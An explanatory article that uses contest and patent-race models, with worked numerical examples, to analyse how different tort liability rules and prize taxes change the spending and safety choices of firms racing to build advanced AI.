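# Liability as a charge on the winner's prize in models of the AI race

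## How race models work and where liability enters them

Several companies are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and economists study that competition with models that grew out of work on patent races and arms races. In these models, firms spend money, and sometimes give up safety, to win a prize that only one of them can have. Few of the models include liability, the legal duty of a firm to compensate the people it harms, but liability affects the race because a firm that expects to pay damages after winning has less to gain from winning. Whether that slows the race or makes its outcome safer depends on which firms must pay and whether they pay only if harm occurs or regardless.

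### A contest between two firms

A contest is a game in which rivals spend resources to raise their chance of winning a prize. They don't get these resources back, win or lose, whereas losing bidders in an ordinary auction keep their money. Economists call this spending "effort" (x), and in an AI race it includes researchers' salaries and computing power. The prize (V) is what winning is worth to a firm before it pays any damages.

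In an illustrative example, with figures not taken from any published model, two equally able firms compete for a prize worth 100. Each can spend either 10 or 30, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Economists call this a Tullock contest. If both spend 10, each wins half the time and expects 50 − 10 = 40. If one firm spends 30 while its rival stays at 10, it wins three times in four and expects 75 − 30 = 45, so it gains by spending more. The rival then wins one time in four and expects 25 − 10 = 15, which it can raise to 50 − 30 = 20 by also spending 30. Once both spend 30, neither gains by cutting back alone.

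That resting point is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no firm gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. An equilibrium need not be good for the firms. If both chose 10, they would have the same even odds and 20 more apiece, but neither can get there by itself. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, looks for the same kind of equilibrium among AI labs that choose how much of their computing power to put into research.

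Models differ in how much they leave to luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between states, using a formula with a parameter for "decisiveness". A clear lead in performance improves the odds only a little when decisiveness is low, while the better performer almost certainly wins when it is very high. The model includes luck because research is uncertain and a weaker team sometimes makes the discovery first. In Gan's calibration, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one third when all three are level.

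### What safety costs a firm

Safety (s) is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a firm's system causes no harm if that firm wins. A firm can pay for safety in two ways, and the race works differently in each case.

Race models treat safety as an expense, a loss of speed, or both. If safety is only an expense, a firm pays for tests and safeguards out of its budget, and its chance of winning doesn't change. Emery-Xu and colleagues model the loss of speed by defining a state's performance as its capability minus its investment in safety, so every gain in safety takes an equal amount off performance and lowers the chance of winning. Computing power gives this trade-off a physical basis. Gan points out that a lab uses the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research, so computing power used for one is not available for the others. The game in *Humans Are More Diverse*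 (2026) includes both the expense and the loss of speed. A company that plays "Safe" pays a fee and moves forward by 1, while a company that plays "Unsafe" pays no fee and moves forward by 1.5. The company in front at the end collects 100, but its unsafe moves raise the risk that it loses everything it has earned.

A firm can weigh the cost of safety against what it would lose if harm occurred, as long as safety requires only money. But when safety work slows development, a firm that cuts it raises its own chance of winning and lowers its rival's, which gives the rival a reason to cut too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) calls this a race to the bottom in restating an influential 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Plaintiffs have already raised this concern in court, alleging that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch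 a day ahead of Google. OpenAI maintains that it tested the model thoroughly.

Firms in these models have some reason to be careful, since a disaster hurts them too. In the 2016 model, a disaster reduces every competitor's payoff to zero. That model also includes enmity, measured as the loss a competitor suffers when a rival wins safely, and Emery-Xu and colleagues keep both features. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. But these payoffs leave out harm to people outside the race, and a firm may ignore even part of the damage to its rivals. In Gan's model, for instance, each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. According to a footnote in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a slower pace would be easier to sustain if firms took losses to society into account. Liability is one legal way to make them do so.

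### Who pays when a system does harm

Tort law lets an injured person sue for compensation without having had a contract with the person who caused the injury. Its two main standards are negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, as an article in Lawfare explains for AI developers, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Courts decide what care was reasonable by considering how foreseeable and grave the harm was and how burdensome the missing safeguards would have been. Under strict liability, a firm may have to pay even if it took all due care.

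Ramakrishnan (2026) finds in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. Strict liability could apply through the law on defective products, parts of which do not require proof of fault, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Legislatures could also impose strict liability directly, as advocates have proposed.

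Negligence law requires reasonable care from both the developers and the deployers of a technology, as AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* notes, so either can be sued. The first large batch of tort suits over general-purpose AI models includes cases against OpenAI, Character.AI and xAI, all of which supplied the systems in dispute. Contracts can still shift the cost to another firm. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, says the largest developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms, which have little ability to test or fix the underlying model.

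The supplier of a harmful system is likely to be a leader in the race, because a system that nobody uses injures few people and the winner's system is widely adopted. Ramakrishnan describes a frontier dominated by a handful of companies. Many race models go further and assume that only the winner deploys its system, so only the winner can cause a disaster. This is a simplification, since several companies sell AI systems at once, and Ramakrishnan points to dangers that don't depend on commercial victory, such as a model used only inside the firm or one stolen from it. Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption and let the loser contribute to the risk. They find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's part in overall safety grows, because each side relies on the other's caution.

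### Two effects of expected damages

Write L for the damages due if harm occurs. A winner whose system is safe with probability s then has an expected liability of (1 − s)L. If only the winner pays, and p is its chance of winning, a firm in the race expects

p × [V − (1 − s)L] − x.

Suppose that both firms in the example have a safety of 0.8 and that damages are 200. Expected liability is 0.2 × 200 = 40, so winning is worth 60 instead of 100. Raising effort from 10 to 30 still increases a firm's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, but that is now worth only 15, and the extra effort costs 20. Both firms therefore stay at 10. This is the first channel, in which a smaller prize weakens the incentive to win. Each firm expects 30 − 10 = 20, the same as without liability when both spent 30, because the 20 it saves on effort happens to equal its expected share of the damages.

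The second channel is safety. A firm that raises its safety from 0.8 to 0.9 halves its expected liability, from 40 to 20. If the firm has an even chance of winning, the improvement is worth 10, so the firm will pay for it if it costs less than 10. If the improvement slows the firm down instead, the firm still gains as long as its chance of winning stays above 37.5 percent, because a 37.5 percent chance of a prize worth 80 equals an even chance of a prize worth 60. Without liability or any other loss from harm, the firm would have no reason to accept a lower chance of winning.

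The channels can work against each other. At a safety of 0.9, winning is worth 80 again, and raising spending from 10 to 30 exactly breaks even. If the systems are any safer, both firms go back to spending 30. Damages that make firms more careful therefore restore part of the prize's value, and with it part of the incentive to race.

How much liability takes from the winner's prize depends on whether the rule is strict liability or negligence. Suppose a court regards a safety level of 0.8 as reasonable care. Under negligence, a firm at that level owes nothing when harm occurs, so the prize stays at 100 and both firms spend 30. The firm has a strong reason to reach the standard but none to exceed it. Under strict liability, the same firm faces the expected bill of 40. Because courts make mistakes and lawsuits cost money, negligence would in practice also reduce a careful winner's prize, though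 by less.

Lawyers draw a similar line between care, which is how cautiously someone does a thing, and activity, which is how much of it they do. A truck driver who takes a long scenic route to the shop exposes more pedestrians to danger, yet few judges would let a jury call the detour negligent. Strict liability would make the driver take the added risk into account. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who favors strict liability for advanced AI, argues on similar grounds that a developer cannot be found negligent for deciding to build or release a dangerous system if it was careful in how it did so. But Ramakrishnan argues that courts can treat the release itself as careless, as they have done for drugs too harmful for anyone to take. If he is right, negligence law covers more of the developers' decisions in the race than the two-firm example allows. Liability would still depend on a finding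 that the release was unreasonable, however, so a winner whose release was judged reasonable would keep its prize.

Under either standard, a firm can't pay more than it has. If a firm in the example could pay only out of its prize of 100, its expected liability would be 20 instead of 40, and it would have less reason to hold back and to take care. The problem grows with the size of the harm. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than a trillion dollars in assets that can release a model in one of two ways, each with a 1 percent risk of disaster. One disaster would cost a trillion dollars and the other five trillion. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to prefer the smaller disaster, because either would bankrupt it. He argues that negligence does give it some reason, because a developer that took the safer course might persuade a jury that it had been careful and so escape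 liability.

### Five ways to charge the firms

Damages that only the winner pays are one of several charges the law could impose in a race. The following five differ in who pays and what triggers payment.

- Winner-only liability: only the firm that won and deployed the harmful system pays. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a close counterpart, since a player there faces the risk of loss from its unsafe choices only if it wins or ties.
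- Shared liability: every entrant pays when the winner's system causes harm, either the full L each or an equal split of one L.
- Own-harm liability: each entrant pays for harm done by its own system, whether or not it wins.
- Flat charge: every entrant pays a fixed sum, regardless of who wins and of whether harm occurs.
- Prize tax: a successful winner gives up a share of the prize, whether or not it was careful. The best-known proposal of this kind is the windfall clause, under which AI firms would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits.

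Only the first three charges depend on harm, so only they reward care through the second channel. The table applies each charge to the two-firm example, with even odds, a safety of 0.8 and damages of 200. The flat charge is 20 and the prize tax is 40 percent. The table also assumes that a losing system does harm as often as a winning one.

| Charge | Expected bill per firm | What winning adds | Gain from raising own safety to 0.9 |
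|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-only liability | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| Shared liability, full L each | 40 | 100 | 10 |
| Shared liability, equal split | 20 | 100 | 5 |
| Own-harm liability | 40 | 100 | 20 |
| Flat charge | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| Prize tax | 20 | 60 | 0 |

The charges in four of the six rows each cost a firm 20 on average, but they affect its behavior differently. Raising effort from 10 to 30 is worthwhile only if a firm gains more than 80 by winning rather than losing. Winner-only liability and the prize tax therefore lower both firms' effort to 10, but only winner-only liability also rewards care. Splitting the damages equally leaves both firms' effort at 30 and gives them half as much reason to be careful as winner-only liability does. The flat charge doesn't change effort or safety as long as both firms stay in the race.

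Charges on every entrant can drive firms out of the race, even where they do not reduce the effort of the firms that remain. A firm enters only if it does at least as well by racing as by staying out, which economists call the participation condition. With both firms spending 30, each expects to gain 20 before any charge. A charge of 20 therefore makes a firm indifferent between entering and staying out. A charge of 40, which a firm faces under own-harm liability or when every entrant owes the full damages, makes staying out the better choice against a rival that spends 30.

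Some entries in the table hold only because the two firms are equally safe. If every entrant owes the full damages and one firm has a safety of 0.9 against its rival's 0.8, the safer firm expects to pay 20 if it wins and 40 if it loses. Winning then adds 120, more than it would with no liability, because it also keeps the rival's riskier system off the market. Under own-harm liability, the loser owes little if hardly anyone uses its system, and the charge is then close to that under winner-only liability.

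## The Tullock contest with damages charged to the winner

The two firms above could spend only 10 or 30, but real firms can spend any amount on a race. Gordon Tullock described the general version of their contest in a 1980 paper on rent-seeking, which means spending money to capture a gain rather than to create one. Economists have since applied it to much more than lobbying. Konrad's *Strategy in contests* groups research and development with litigation, elections, military conflict and sport as competitions of this general kind. In *A generalized Tullock contest*, Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2010) cite work showing that, under certain conditions, patent races give their players the same incentives as Tullock's contest.

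Models of AI development also use Tullock's formula. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses it for the chance that a developer wins. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a formula of the same type to divide profits between two firms that are both in the market. Tullock's contest does not include accidents or courts. Except where a paper is named, the liability results below come from adding both to his payoffs, not from published work.

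### What equal firms spend

If a firm spends x and its rivals spend Y between them, its chance of winning is

p = x / (x + Y).

Each extra unit of effort helps less than the one before. One more unit raises the chance of winning by about Y/(x + Y)², and the firm keeps spending until that gain, multiplied by the prize V, is worth no more than the 1 that the unit costs. With n equal firms, Y is (n − 1)x and the total is nx, so spending stops where V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1. Each firm's effort is therefore

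x = (n − 1)V/n².

Two firms racing for a prize of 100 spend 25 each. Each wins half the time, so its expected gain is 50 − 25 = 25. With more rivals, each firm spends less but the group spends more. Three firms spend about 67 in total and ten firms spend 90, which leaves each of the ten an expected gain of only 1. In general, when n firms race for a prize V, each has an expected gain of V/n².

Chowdhury and Sheremeta also give the usual general form, which raises each firm's effort to a power r before taking the shares. A higher r makes the race more decisive. The figures above and the examples below use r = 1. Two firms spend rV/4 each, as long as r is no more than 2. At r = 1.5 they would each spend 37.5 and expect to gain only 12.5, so a more decisive race leaves them less to pay any charge with.

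### Damages and the choice of safety

Under winner-only liability, the same formula applies to the reduced prize, V − (1 − s)L, so effort falls in the same proportion as the prize. If safety is 0.5 and damages are 40, the winner expects to pay 20. This reduces the prize from 100 to 80, and two firms spend 20 each instead of 25.

Firms also choose how safe to be. Suppose that a safety level of s costs ks²/2, where a higher k means that safety is more expensive. With k at 40, going from 0 to 0.5 costs 5, and going from 0.5 to 1 costs another 15. The firm pays this during development, before it knows whether it will win, and the spending doesn't slow it down. (A later section covers safety that costs speed.) The firm then expects

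p × [V − (1 − s)L] − x − ks²/2.

A small improvement in safety saves the firm L times that improvement, but only if it wins. The expected saving per unit of safety is therefore pL, while the cost per unit is ks. The firm improves its safety until the two are equal. Since each of n equal firms wins with probability 1/n, this gives

s = L/(nk),

up to a maximum of 1. Two firms facing damages of 40 choose a safety of 0.5.

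The n in this formula accounts for the dilution of safety as more firms compete. Every firm pays for its precautions, but they save it money only if it wins, so a firm with many rivals will probably never benefit from them. The table shows the effect of adding firms when V = 100, L = 40 and k = 40.

| Firms | Safety | Total effort | Total effort without liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 40 | 50 |
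| 3 | 0.33 | 49 | 67 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 54 | 80 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 58 | 90 |

Adding firms weakens liability's effect on care but strengthens its effect on total effort. Ten firms take very little care, so the winner can expect to pay 36 in damages. These expected damages cut total effort by more than a third, compared with a fifth when there are two firms.

Dilution depends on when firms spend on safety. If a firm could add all its safeguards after winning, only the winner would pay for them, and it would be certain to benefit from them. It would choose a safety of 1 at a cost of 20. The prize would still be worth 80, so both firms would still spend 20 on the race, and each would expect a gain of 20. Dilution is therefore a problem mainly for precautions that a firm must build in early, and less so for tests and controls that it can add just before release.

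Low safety isn't always too little safety, either. Suppose that damages equal the actual harm of 40 and that only the winner's system can hurt anyone, so the loser's precautions benefit nobody. With two firms at a safety of 0.5, expected harm is 20 and precautions cost 5 per firm, for a total of 30. Full safety would prevent all the harm but cost 20 per firm, for a total of 40. A planner who had to pay for both firms' precautions in advance would also choose 0.5.

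Firms take too little care when the damages are less than the harm. If the harm were 400 but a firm could pay only 40, the firm would still choose a care level of 0.5. Expected harm would be 200, although the two firms could have prevented all of it by spending a total of 40.

Raising damages slows the race only up to a point. At damages of 20, two firms each choose a safety of 0.25 and spend 21.25 on the race. At 40, safety is 0.5 and spending falls to its lowest level, 20, because the winner's expected bill is highest there. Beyond that, the firms' extra care reduces the expected bill faster than the higher damages increase it, so spending rises again. At 60, safety is 0.75 and spending is back at 21.25. At 80, the firms are fully safe and each spends 25 on the race, as it would without liability. But each also pays 20 for safety, so its expected gain is 5 instead of 25.

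### The same race under each rule

The next table shows the results of each rule for two firms with V = 100, L = 40 and k = 40. "Value of winning" is a firm's payoff if it wins minus its payoff if it loses. Effort and the cost of safety cancel out because the firm pays them in both cases.

| Rule | Value of winning | Effort per firm | Safety | Payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 100 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
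| Winner-only liability | 80 | 20 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Shared liability, full L each | 100 | 25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shared liability, one L split equally | 100 | 25 | 0.25 | 8.75 |
| Own-harm liability | 100 | 25 | 1 | 5 |
| Flat charge of F | 100 | 25 | 0 | 25 − F |

Winner-only liability is the only rule here that reduces effort. In Chowdhury and Sheremeta's generalized contest, the loser can also receive something or suffer a loss, and effort depends on the gap between the winning and losing prizes. When two firms bear their own costs, each spends a quarter of that gap. Under winner-only liability, the winner has 80 after its expected bill and the loser has nothing, so the gap is 80. If both must pay the full damages, the winner still has 80, but the loser expects to pay 20. The gap is 100 again because losing no longer avoids the bill.

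The same reasoning applies to models in which a disaster hurts everyone. Jensen and colleagues assume that every player suffers a loss if disaster strikes, whoever wins. They don't model liability, but this loss resembles shared liability for the full amount. When players are equally safe, the loss falls equally on winner and loser, so it gives neither a direct reason to compete less. It can still affect the race by changing how much safety the players choose.

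Making both firms liable for the full amount produces the same safety as winner-only liability. In both cases a firm's own precautions matter only if it wins, and they then save it the full 40. But the two firms together expect to pay 40 in damages instead of 20. Splitting a single L between them lowers the total to 30, but safety falls to 0.25 because half the benefit of the winner's precautions goes to the loser. With n firms and an equal split, safety is L/(n²k), where one factor of n comes from the chance of winning and the other from each firm's share of the damages.

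Own-harm liability produces the most care because precautions save a firm the full L whether it wins or loses. Each firm spends 20 on safety to avoid an expected bill of 40. But this result assumes that losing systems do as much harm as winning ones. If losing systems do no harm, the rule is equivalent to winner-only liability.

Most cases would fall in between. Suppose the loser keeps some customers and its system would do one fifth as much harm as the winner's. Each firm then chooses a safety of 0.6, spends 21.8 on the race and gets a payoff of 11.4. The gap between winning and losing is smaller than 100 because the winner's larger business exposes it to larger claims. Own-harm liability can therefore slow a race a little when damages grow with a firm's market share.

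### Other ways to change the gap

Raising the loser's payoff reduces effort in the same way as a charge on winning. In one version of Chowdhury and Sheremeta's contest, a firm's spending also benefits its rival, as research often does. If the loser gains 1 for every 1 the winner spends, and the winner gains nothing from the loser's spending, two firms racing for 100 spend 20 each, the same as under winner-only liability in the table. A rule requiring the winner to share technical knowledge could therefore slow this race as much as damages do, though it would give firms no reason to be careful.

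Protecting losers from their own costs increases effort. Chowdhury and Sheremeta describe a 1995 model of entrepreneurs who borrow to pay for research and go bankrupt if they lose, so only the winner repays its loan. Each then spends a third of the prize instead of a quarter. If liability reduces the prize to 80, each spends 26.7, which is more than a firm using its own money would spend without liability. Borrowing can therefore cancel the reduction in effort caused by damages if lenders don't charge enough interest to cover their risk.

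*Tullock's contest with reimbursements* (Matros and Armanios, 2009) finds that refunding the loser's costs minimizes net total spending, meaning spending minus refunds, while refunding the winner's maximizes it. If two firms race for a prize of 100 and the loser is refunded, each spends 33. Net spending is then 33 instead of the 50 it would be without refunds, but the total spent on development rises from 50 to 67. The refund would therefore appeal to someone worried about wasted money but not to someone worried about the speed of the race.

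Taxes can also reduce the gap, depending on what a firm may deduct. Chowdhury and Sheremeta's general contest includes a two-player version of the model in Glazer and Konrad's 1999 paper on taxing rent-seeking. A 20 percent tax on the whole prize lowers the value of winning to 80 and effort to 20. If the winner can deduct its effort, effort falls only to 23.5. If losers can also deduct theirs, perhaps against profits from another business, effort stays at 25, because the tax then reduces the costs of racing by the same proportion as the rewards. Damages resemble the tax on the whole prize, since a court doesn't reduce an award because the defendant spent heavily on research, but unlike damages, the tax leaves safety at zero.

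So far, lower effort has not affected safety by itself. Jensen and colleagues connect the two in a model where firms divide their computing power between performance and safety, and where better performance can make a system harder to keep safe. They find that when firms are identical, a higher price for computing power makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Here θ measures how strongly better performance undermines safety, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance, respectively, improve with more computing power. If α and β are equal, θ must be above 1.

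Slowing both kinds of work helps if scaling them up together makes systems more dangerous. Otherwise it hurts, because firms also cut their safety work. The same is true of shrinking the prize if firms would lose only the prize in a disaster. Only the ratio of the prize to the price of computing power then matters, so cutting the prize by a fifth has the same effect as raising that price by a quarter. A prize tax could therefore make the outcome safer or more dangerous, depending on technical facts about AI.

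### When a charge drives firms out

Economists call a flat charge neutral because it keeps the gap between winning and losing at 100 and so doesn't change effort. This holds only while each firm expects to do at least as well by racing as by staying out (the participation condition). In the two-firm race, each firm expects a payoff of 25 before the charge, so both stay in if the charge is at most 25.

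Suppose the charge is 30. If both firms enter, each loses 5, so one does better by leaving, though the model doesn't determine which of the two identical firms that is. Under Tullock's formula, a lone entrant wins with any effort, so the remaining firm spends almost nothing and keeps about 70 after the charge. Charges up to 25 had no effect, but a charge of 30 ends the race.

In a larger field the change is more gradual. Each of n firms expects a profit of V/n² before the charge, so with a flat charge of F, at most √(V/F) firms can compete without expecting a loss. If ten firms are competing for 100, a charge of 4 drives out five. Total effort falls only from 90 to 80 because each remaining firm spends 16 instead of 9, so a regulator who watched only those firms would see effort rise after the charge.

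Liability rules can also drive firms out. In the table, two firms each have a payoff of zero under shared liability for the full amount, so slightly higher damages would make one of them leave. With three firms and the same damages of 40, all three would stay only under winner-only liability, where the payoff per firm is 5.9. It is −1.0 if the firms split one L, −8.9 under own-harm liability and −17.8 if each owes the full amount.

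Exit complicates the comparison between the rules, because each firm that leaves reduces both total effort and dilution. A firm left alone under shared liability would choose full safety, because it would be certain to win and to pay for any harm. Whether that is a good outcome depends on things the contest leaves out, such as what a monopoly would charge and whether the remaining firm is the most careful one.

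The result also depends on whether leaving the race ends a firm's liability. A firm that can avoid the damages by never entering compares its expected payoff from racing with zero. Chowdhury and Sheremeta instead require that a firm do at least as well in equilibrium as it would by losing. Two firms that each owe the full damages easily meet this condition, since each expects 0 from the race and a loser expects −20 before counting its effort. If the law charged all AI companies, including those that had stopped racing, staying out would not avoid the charge, so the charge would drive fewer firms away. Jensen and colleagues don't let players leave, and they name entry and exit as a possible extension of their model.

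### Damages in a patent race

The closest published model to winner-only liability is in Baumann and Heine's *Innovation, Tort Law, and Competition* (2013). Several firms try to develop the same product, and the first to succeed gets a monopoly while the others get nothing. Each firm chooses its hazard rate, which is its chance of succeeding at any given moment. A higher rate costs more and makes harm more likely, because it leaves less time to find defects. The winner alone pays damages because no other firm sells the product.

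Baumann and Heine find that higher damages slow the race and that more competitors speed it up. A single firm that pays for exactly the harm it causes chooses the best pace for society. With two or more firms, damages have to exceed the harm. Each firm gains by getting ahead but ignores the profits that its rivals lose as a result, so all of them launch too early. The best ratio of damages to harm works out as

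1 + (n − 1) × (expected profit per firm) / (ε × expected harm),

where ε is the percentage by which the risk of harm rises when a firm speeds up by 1 percent. With three firms, an expected profit equal to half the expected harm and an ε of 2, for example, damages should be one and a half times the harm. More rivals or larger profits call for higher damages. Baumann and Heine conclude that courts should regularly award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond compensation, for harmful innovations. They suggest paying the extra amount to the public, so that victims and lawyers don't gain from unnecessary lawsuits.

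Their argument for higher damages is not about dilution. In the Tullock contest, doubling the damages from 40 to 80 raises safety to 1 but also brings effort back to 25. Safety and effort can't rise together in the patent race, where a single choice sets both speed and risk, so a firm becomes safer only by slowing down. Which model fits AI better depends on whether developers can make their systems safer without slowing down. If they can, punitive damages may make systems safer without making the race less intense.

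Baumann and Heine also assume that the winner can pass expected damages on to its customers, who are the people harmed in their model. When damages rise, customers expect more compensation, so the product is worth more to them and the winner can raise its price by the full amount of the extra expected damages. The winner's profit therefore doesn't fall, which removes the direct effect of a smaller prize. Higher damages slow the race only because each firm can save money by being more careful.

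Compensation for outsiders is different, because buyers have no reason to pay more for a product when someone else would receive the damages. An AI disaster could harm many people who never used the system, and the winner would then bear more of the cost itself. But firms may find other ways to pass it on. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers a company that supplies an AI model to other firms, which build products with it. Making the supplier liable directly increases investment in safety but indirectly reduces it, because lower profits leave everyone with less to invest. The nature of the safety-related costs determines which effect is stronger. In one case, the supplier recovers the whole charge through higher access fees, and neither investment nor profits change. If a leading developer could do the same, liability would not reduce its prize.

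Baumann and Heine acknowledge two other considerations that weaken the case for punitive damages. Inventions often help later inventors, and a slower race delays those benefits. If a regulator must also approve products before sale, as with new drugs, high damages matter less the better the regulator can judge whether development was too hasty. Liability may still be useful, because the firm usually knows more about its product than the regulator does.

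### Testing winners for doping

An athlete who dopes is like a firm that skips precautions to gain an advantage, and testing only the winner is like winner-only liability. Stowe and Gilpatric (2010), in *Cheating and Enforcement in Asymmetric Rank‐Order Tournaments*, study contests in which rank determines the prize and one player starts ahead. They find that choosing whom to audit by starting position or final rank deters all cheating more efficiently than auditing everyone with equal probability. Similarly, in the liability table, winner-only liability produces the same care as charging both firms in full, with half the expected payments.

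*Contests with doping* (Ryvkin 2009) finds that in a winner-take-all contest, under fairly general conditions, the best frequency of random testing rises with the number of participants. In the liability model, damages must rise too, in proportion to the number of firms, to keep safety at the same level. A regulator can test athletes more often, but a court can only raise the damages for each accident, and the firm's assets limit how much it can pay.

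Doping models also suggest that a smaller prize may not always lead to better behavior. *Cheating in contests* (2016) examines a Tullock contest in which athletes choose honest effort and drugs, and authorities can regulate doping by monitoring more or lowering the prize. When drugs can replace honest effort, stricter regulation may increase doping. It can also reduce honest effort, and in that model it always does when drugs and effort reinforce each other. Neither problem arises in the liability model above, because skipping precautions there saves a firm money without improving its chance of winning.

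## Unequal rivals: who leaves the race and who wins it

When rivals are identical, liability can change how hard they race and how careful they are, but each still has the same chance of winning. Real developers differ in skill, money and caution. A charge that costs one firm more than another can improve the safer firm's chance of winning or make a firm leave the race.

### A race that only the strongest team enters

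Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, model a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches human intelligence on any kind of problem. They call the race an all-pay contest because every team pays for its research, win or lose. Unlike Tullock's contest, theirs can end with no winner. If team i invests xᵢ and its rival invests xⱼ, team i succeeds with probability

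pᵢ = aᵢxᵢ / (bᵢ + xᵢ + xⱼ).

Here a is the highest chance the team can have with its technology and knowledge, and b measures how hard the research is. When b is above zero, the team's chance stays below a even if its rival invests nothing.

The teams also differ from Tullock's firms in that each tries to maximize its chance of winning, not its profit, as long as it expects to break even. A team therefore keeps investing until its expected winnings just cover its costs. For a prize of V and a cost of c per unit of investment, it reaches that point when the two teams' combined investment equals aV/c − b. Naudé and Dimitri, who set the prize to 1, call this number the team's competition coefficient.

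Suppose, using illustrative figures that are not from the paper, that the prize is 100, c is 1 and b is 10 for both teams, while a is 0.5 for the stronger team and 0.4 for the weaker one. Their coefficients are then 40 and 30. The stronger team invests 40 and succeeds with probability 0.4. At that level of investment, the weaker team would lose money on anything it spent, so it stays out. With any number of teams, only those with the highest coefficient invest. If several teams share the highest coefficient, any division of the investment among them is an equilibrium.

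Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the number of serious competitors will probably stay small, perhaps half a dozen. They find this reassuring because more teams mean more danger in the 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Gan cites a newer model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting the industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

But the weaker team stays out only because the stronger one spends everything it expects to earn. If the stronger team wanted profit instead, it would invest less, and the weaker team would enter. In the example, the stronger team would invest 8 and the weaker team 22, giving the weaker team a 22 percent chance of success against the stronger team's 10 percent. If both wanted profit, they would invest about 12 and 8. Naudé and Dimitri prove the general version of the mixed case, although the summary just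 before their model reverses the result.

The teams' goals also determine how much the remaining team spends after a rival leaves. A lone firm in Tullock's contest spends almost nothing, because any effort is enough to win. The lone team in this example still spends 40, because more research always improves its chance of finding AGI. Driving out competitors would therefore do little to slow a developer that cares more about success than profit.

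### Second prizes, taxes and public procurement

Naudé and Dimitri then add an intermediate prize for an advanced system that falls short of AGI. This makes research more rewarding, so teams invest more. If the stronger team in the example also had up to a 50 percent chance of an intermediate prize worth 40, it would invest 60 instead of 40, and its chance of finding AGI would rise from 40 to about 43 percent.

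Naudé and Dimitri recommend that governments offer such prizes by buying innovative AI systems from developers. A government could require the developers to build in constraints, such as limits on a system's autonomy, and could coordinate the search so that teams compete less. It could also pay for related inventions. Naudé and Dimitri expect larger investments to improve research quality and keep out teams that can't afford them. They acknowledge that the same investments make AGI more likely to arrive, which they think makes public control more urgent.

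Under one proposed tax, a government would rate the winning system's friendliness, f, from 0 to 1 and take a share 1 − f of the prize. The winner would keep the whole prize if its system were rated 1 and lose all of it if the system were rated 0, whereas the prize taxes considered so far ignore whether the winner was careful. A tax at rate t changes the competition coefficient to (1 − t)aV/c − b, so the team invests less. In the example, the stronger team would give up at a tax rate of 80 percent.

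Winner-only liability enters the formula in the same way, because expected damages also reduce the prize. Suppose the stronger team expects to pay 30 in damages if it wins, and the weaker team expects to pay nothing because it is more careful. The stronger team's coefficient falls from 40 to 25, below the weaker team's 30, and only the weaker team stays in the race. At expected damages of 19, the stronger team would still have kept its rival out. Because only one team stays in the race, a small error in the damages could leave the wrong one in.

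Teams in this model don't choose how safe to be. The government sets the friendliness rating, and neither investment nor the tax affects it. Naudé and Dimitri prove that a tax reduces investment in AGI, but not that it makes AGI friendlier. For that, teams would have to respond to the tax by taking more care, which costs money. Since the teams already spend all their expected winnings, a tax could leave them less for safety work. The case for procurement has the same gap, because larger research budgets improve safety only if teams spend some of the money on it.

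### A careful firm against a careless one

A Tullock contest between profit-seeking firms gives a less extreme result. Suppose the prize is again 100 and two firms are equally good at research, but firm A is careful and firm B is careless. Expected damages are 10 if A wins and 40 if B wins. For now, their levels of care are fixed.

Under winner-only liability, winning is worth 90 to A and 60 to B. In a two-firm Tullock contest, firms spend in proportion to what winning is worth to them, so A wins with probability 90/(90 + 60) = 0.6. Their total effort is the product of the two values divided by their sum, 5,400/150 = 36, compared with 50 without liability. The charge slows the race and makes the safer firm more likely to win.

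The next table compares the rules, with the value of winning defined as before. Expected harm is calculated on the assumption that damages equal the harm and that only the winner's system can cause it.

| Rule | Value of winning (A, B) | A's chance of winning | Total effort | Payoff (A, B) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 100, 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 25, 25 | 25 |
| Winner-only liability | 90, 60 | 0.60 | 36 | 32.4, 9.6 | 22 |
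| Shared liability, full L each | 130, 70 | 0.65 | 45.5 | 14.9, −1.4 | 20.5 |
| Shared liability, one L split equally | 115, 85 | 0.575 | 48.9 | 18.0, 10.4 | 22.75 |
| Prize tax of 28 percent | 72, 72 | 0.50 | 36 | 18, 18 | 25 |

The prize tax slows the race exactly as much as winner-only liability does, but it takes the same amount from both firms, so their odds of winning stay even.

Shared liability for the full amount favors the careful firm most. If A wins, it keeps 90 after its expected bill. If B wins, A gets no prize and still expects to pay 40 for harm done by B's system. A is therefore 130 better off winning than losing, and it spends 29.6 on the race, up from 25 without liability. B has less at stake, because losing to a careful rival costs it only 10. The careful firm races harder to keep the careless one from winning. The same motive appears without any liability in *Strategic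 Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

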